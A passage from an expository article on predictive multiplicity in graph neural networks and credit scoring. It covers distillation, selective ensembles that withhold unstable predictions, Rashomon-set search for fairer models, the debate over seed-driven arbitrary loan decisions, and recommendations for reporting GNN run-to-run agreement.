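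Distillation also hides disagreement among the teachers when the student learns from their average prediction. The student's target for a customer's repayment probability is 0.6 whether all ten teachers predict 0.6 or six predict 1 and four predict 0. An MLP student may match its teachers' predictions, but it can't use the edges, so it may rely on different evidence. Two students that start from different random weights may also disagree with each other. A 2023 paper, *Distilling Influences to Mitigate Prediction Churn in Graph Neural Networks*, proposed distillation as a remedy for disagreement, but no newer study seems to have measured how often students of separately trained GNN ensembles agree.

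### Withholding unstable predictions

A model can also abstain, or withhold its prediction. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) let several models vote and apply a statistical test to the two classes with the most votes. The test computes the probability of a split at least this uneven if each vote were equally likely to go to either class. If that probability is above a chosen limit $\alpha$, the ensemble abstains.

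With ten models and $\alpha = 0.05$, a nine-to-one vote passes (probability 0.021) and an eight-to-two vote fails (0.109). Five models can never pass, because even a unanimous vote has a probability of 0.0625. Black and colleagues prove that the chance of returning a class other than the one most runs would choose is at most $\alpha$. In their experiments outside graph learning, ten-model ensembles withheld 1% to 5% of predictions in most cases, and ensembles trained with different seeds gave no conflicting answers.

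The decision to withhold an answer can also depend on the seeds. For the customer with the 90% to 10% split, ten models withhold the answer 26% of the time.

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, instead set a minimum for self-consistency, the share of pairs of models that agree on a case:

$$SC = 1 - \frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}$$

Here $B_0$ and $B_1$ are the numbers of models that choose each class, and $B$ is their total. With many models, a minimum $SC$ of 0.75 withholds a prediction if more than about 15% of the models choose the minority class. With five models, one disagreeing model lowers $SC$ to 0.6, so the same minimum requires all five to agree.

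They trained 101 random forests, which combine decision trees, on random resamples of Adult, a standard census dataset. A single forest had an error rate of 17%. With a minimum of 0.75, the ensemble's error rate was 8% on the cases it answered and close to 40% on those it withheld. However, on COMPAS, a re-arrest dataset, almost half the cases fell below the same minimum, so the ensemble withheld its predictions for them. Withholding can also affect groups unequally. On Adult, the ensemble withheld predictions for men more often than for women.

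For GNNs, the 2022 CiteSeer figures give a rough estimate of the benefit. Keeping only the predictions on which two GATs agree would leave 10.3% of the papers unclassified and give 73% accuracy on the rest, compared with 69% for one model on all papers. Most of the errors that the two models share would remain.

The GNN methods proposed since then use a learned confidence score instead of disagreement between runs. *Node Classification With Integrated Reject Option* (Bhaskar, Gayen and colleagues, 2024) adds an output to a GAT to determine whether it classifies a node or abstains. On Cora, accuracy was 81.7% without abstention and, with a target of classifying 80% of papers, 89.1% on the papers it classified. If abstention did not change the underlying predictions, the model would have been right on about half of the papers it left unclassified.

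In *AbstainGNN*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) did the same for whole graphs by training a small second GNN to predict whether the first is right. They compared it with seven other methods, including one that simply withholds low-probability predictions. When the models made predictions for 80% of the graphs, the error rate on the molecules of NCI1 was 25.7% for AbstainGNN and 27.9% for the simple method. On the much smaller MUTAG, the rates were 11.5% and 16.3%, but that gap is only one or two molecules per test set.

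Neither study reports whether retrained models withhold predictions for the same cases. No published work seems to have tested selective ensembles or a self-consistency limit on GNNs that classify nodes. Someone must also decide each withheld case, and two loan officers may disagree, just as two models may.

### Choosing among equals by a second criterion

A bank that wants a fair model could add a fairness penalty to the training loss, but suitable penalties can be hard to design. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) describes searching for a fair model instead. The bank trains many models, keeps those whose accuracy is close to the best, and chooses the fairest of these. It could also choose by another criterion, such as simplicity or robustness. The bank has to train many models but run only one.

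Sometimes the simplest model is the obvious choice. Parikh cites results on FICO, a credit-scoring dataset without a graph, where logistic regression had an AUC of 0.801, a neural network 0.792 and a random forest 0.757. A bank could use logistic regression, the simplest of the three, without lowering its AUC. On Credit, where an MLP was more accurate than the GNNs, the bank could use the MLP and ignore the graph's edges.

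For some models, one can compute the set of good alternatives without training each one. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, did this for image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with learned examples, called prototypes. They fixed everything except the last layer. Near its best weights $w^*$, the models with a loss of at most $\theta$ approximately satisfy

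$$\tfrac12 (w-w^*)^\top H\,(w-w^*) \le \theta - \ell^*$$

where $\ell^*$ is the lowest loss and $H$ measures how sharply the loss rises in each direction. Suppose the loss may rise by 0.02. If we change one weight at a time, a weight with a curvature of 1 can move by 0.2, and one with a curvature of 0.01 can move by 2. A user can then ask for a model that ignores a particular prototype, and the calculation either provides one or shows that no model in the set will do. It took under 20 minutes for each trained network.

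Donnelly and colleagues did not test the same calculation on graphs, but it should work for a GNN's last layer. A bank could use it to find a model that ignores a suspicious part of the representation. The calculation would leave the message passing unchanged, so it would miss models that combine information from neighbours differently.

Searching can also find models that only look better. Suppose 20 models all wrongly refuse one group of customers five percentage points more often than another, and the measured gaps vary independently around this value with a standard deviation of two points. The smallest measured gap will average about 1.3 points, even though the models are equally unfair. In practice, the bank would measure every model on the same customers, so the estimates would tend to err in the same direction and the effect would be smaller. Measuring the chosen model again on new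 customers would expose the error. Ganesh and colleagues warn that a company could exploit this deliberately by searching until a model passes a regulator's test.

### The dispute over arbitrary decisions

A random seed contains no information about whether a customer will repay, so many people object to letting it affect a loan decision. Parikh notes that approval may depend on which of several equally good models a lender happened to select. Ganesh and colleagues cite a comparison with a judge who decides cases by flipping a coin.

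Others see the same freedom as an opportunity. If many models are equally accurate, a lender can choose a fairer or simpler one instead of giving up accuracy to correct the flaws of a single good model.

Cooper and colleagues reply that choosing one model only moves the arbitrariness to the choice of model. They are partly right. Suppose 12 of 50 equally accurate models meet the bank's fairness limit. The bank can give a customer its reason for rejecting the other 38, but it has no such reason to prefer one of the 12, and they may still disagree about individual customers. Selection therefore reduces the arbitrariness without removing it, and the bank could handle what remains by voting or withholding predictions.

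Switching between equally accurate models also preserves accuracy only on average. If two equally accurate binary classifiers disagree on 10% of customers, switching from one to the other makes the decision wrong for 5% of customers and corrects it for another 5%.

Removing randomness can also have a downside. Suppose a customer would repay a loan, but 90% of runs predict default. If three banks each use one independent run of the same setup, the chance that at least one approves the loan is 27%. If each bank instead uses a majority vote of five independent runs, the chance falls to 2.5%. Ganesh and colleagues discuss Creel and Hellman's 2022 argument that arbitrariness in hiring is not wrong in itself, but may be worse if a whole sector applies the same rule and shuts out the same people everywhere.

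How much this argument matters depends on whether people have another chance. Ganesh and colleagues contrast hiring, where applicants usually approach several companies, with law and medicine, where there is often a single decision. In banking, the case for reviewing disputed predictions by hand is stronger for accounts frozen on suspicion of fraud than for loans, because a loan applicant can try another bank while a customer with a frozen account cannot easily get a second opinion.

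### What to report about a GNN

A report should state how many runs there were, whether they differed in their seeds, labelled nodes or hardware, and whether the researchers left any out. In *Rethinking Epistemic Uncertainty in Node Classification through Information Growth* (2026), the uncertainty estimated from ten seeds did not shrink as artificial graphs grew, but the uncertainty estimated by also resampling the graph did shrink. Varying only the seed therefore does not show how much additional data would help.

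The mean, standard deviation and range of the models' accuracies show whether the models are about equally accurate. If researchers kept only the best runs, they should report the cutoff and the number of runs that met it.

**Agreement for each node.** A report should give the distribution of disagreement across nodes as well as the average. Ambiguity is hard to compare between studies that used different numbers of runs. For example, the customer with the 90% to 10% split would count as ambiguous 41% of the time with five runs and 88% with 20. Figures for single nodes are also imprecise. If two of 20 runs choose the minority class, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 1% to 32%. If the system withholds predictions, the report should state how often it does so for each group of people.

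**Agreement between explanations** should be measured only across runs that predict the same class, and the report should name the explainer and state how much its results vary for a single model. Accuracy can miss large differences between explanations. Sahoo and Mishra found that for GCNs trained with five seeds on PubMed, the lists of the 20 most important features had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.24, or about eight shared features. Weighting the explanations by the model's confidence raised this only to 0.241. On German Credit, a dataset of loan applicants, Black and colleagues found that similarly accurate models agreed on average on fewer than two of their five most important features. A bank using such models could therefore give different reasons for the same loan refusal, depending on the seed.
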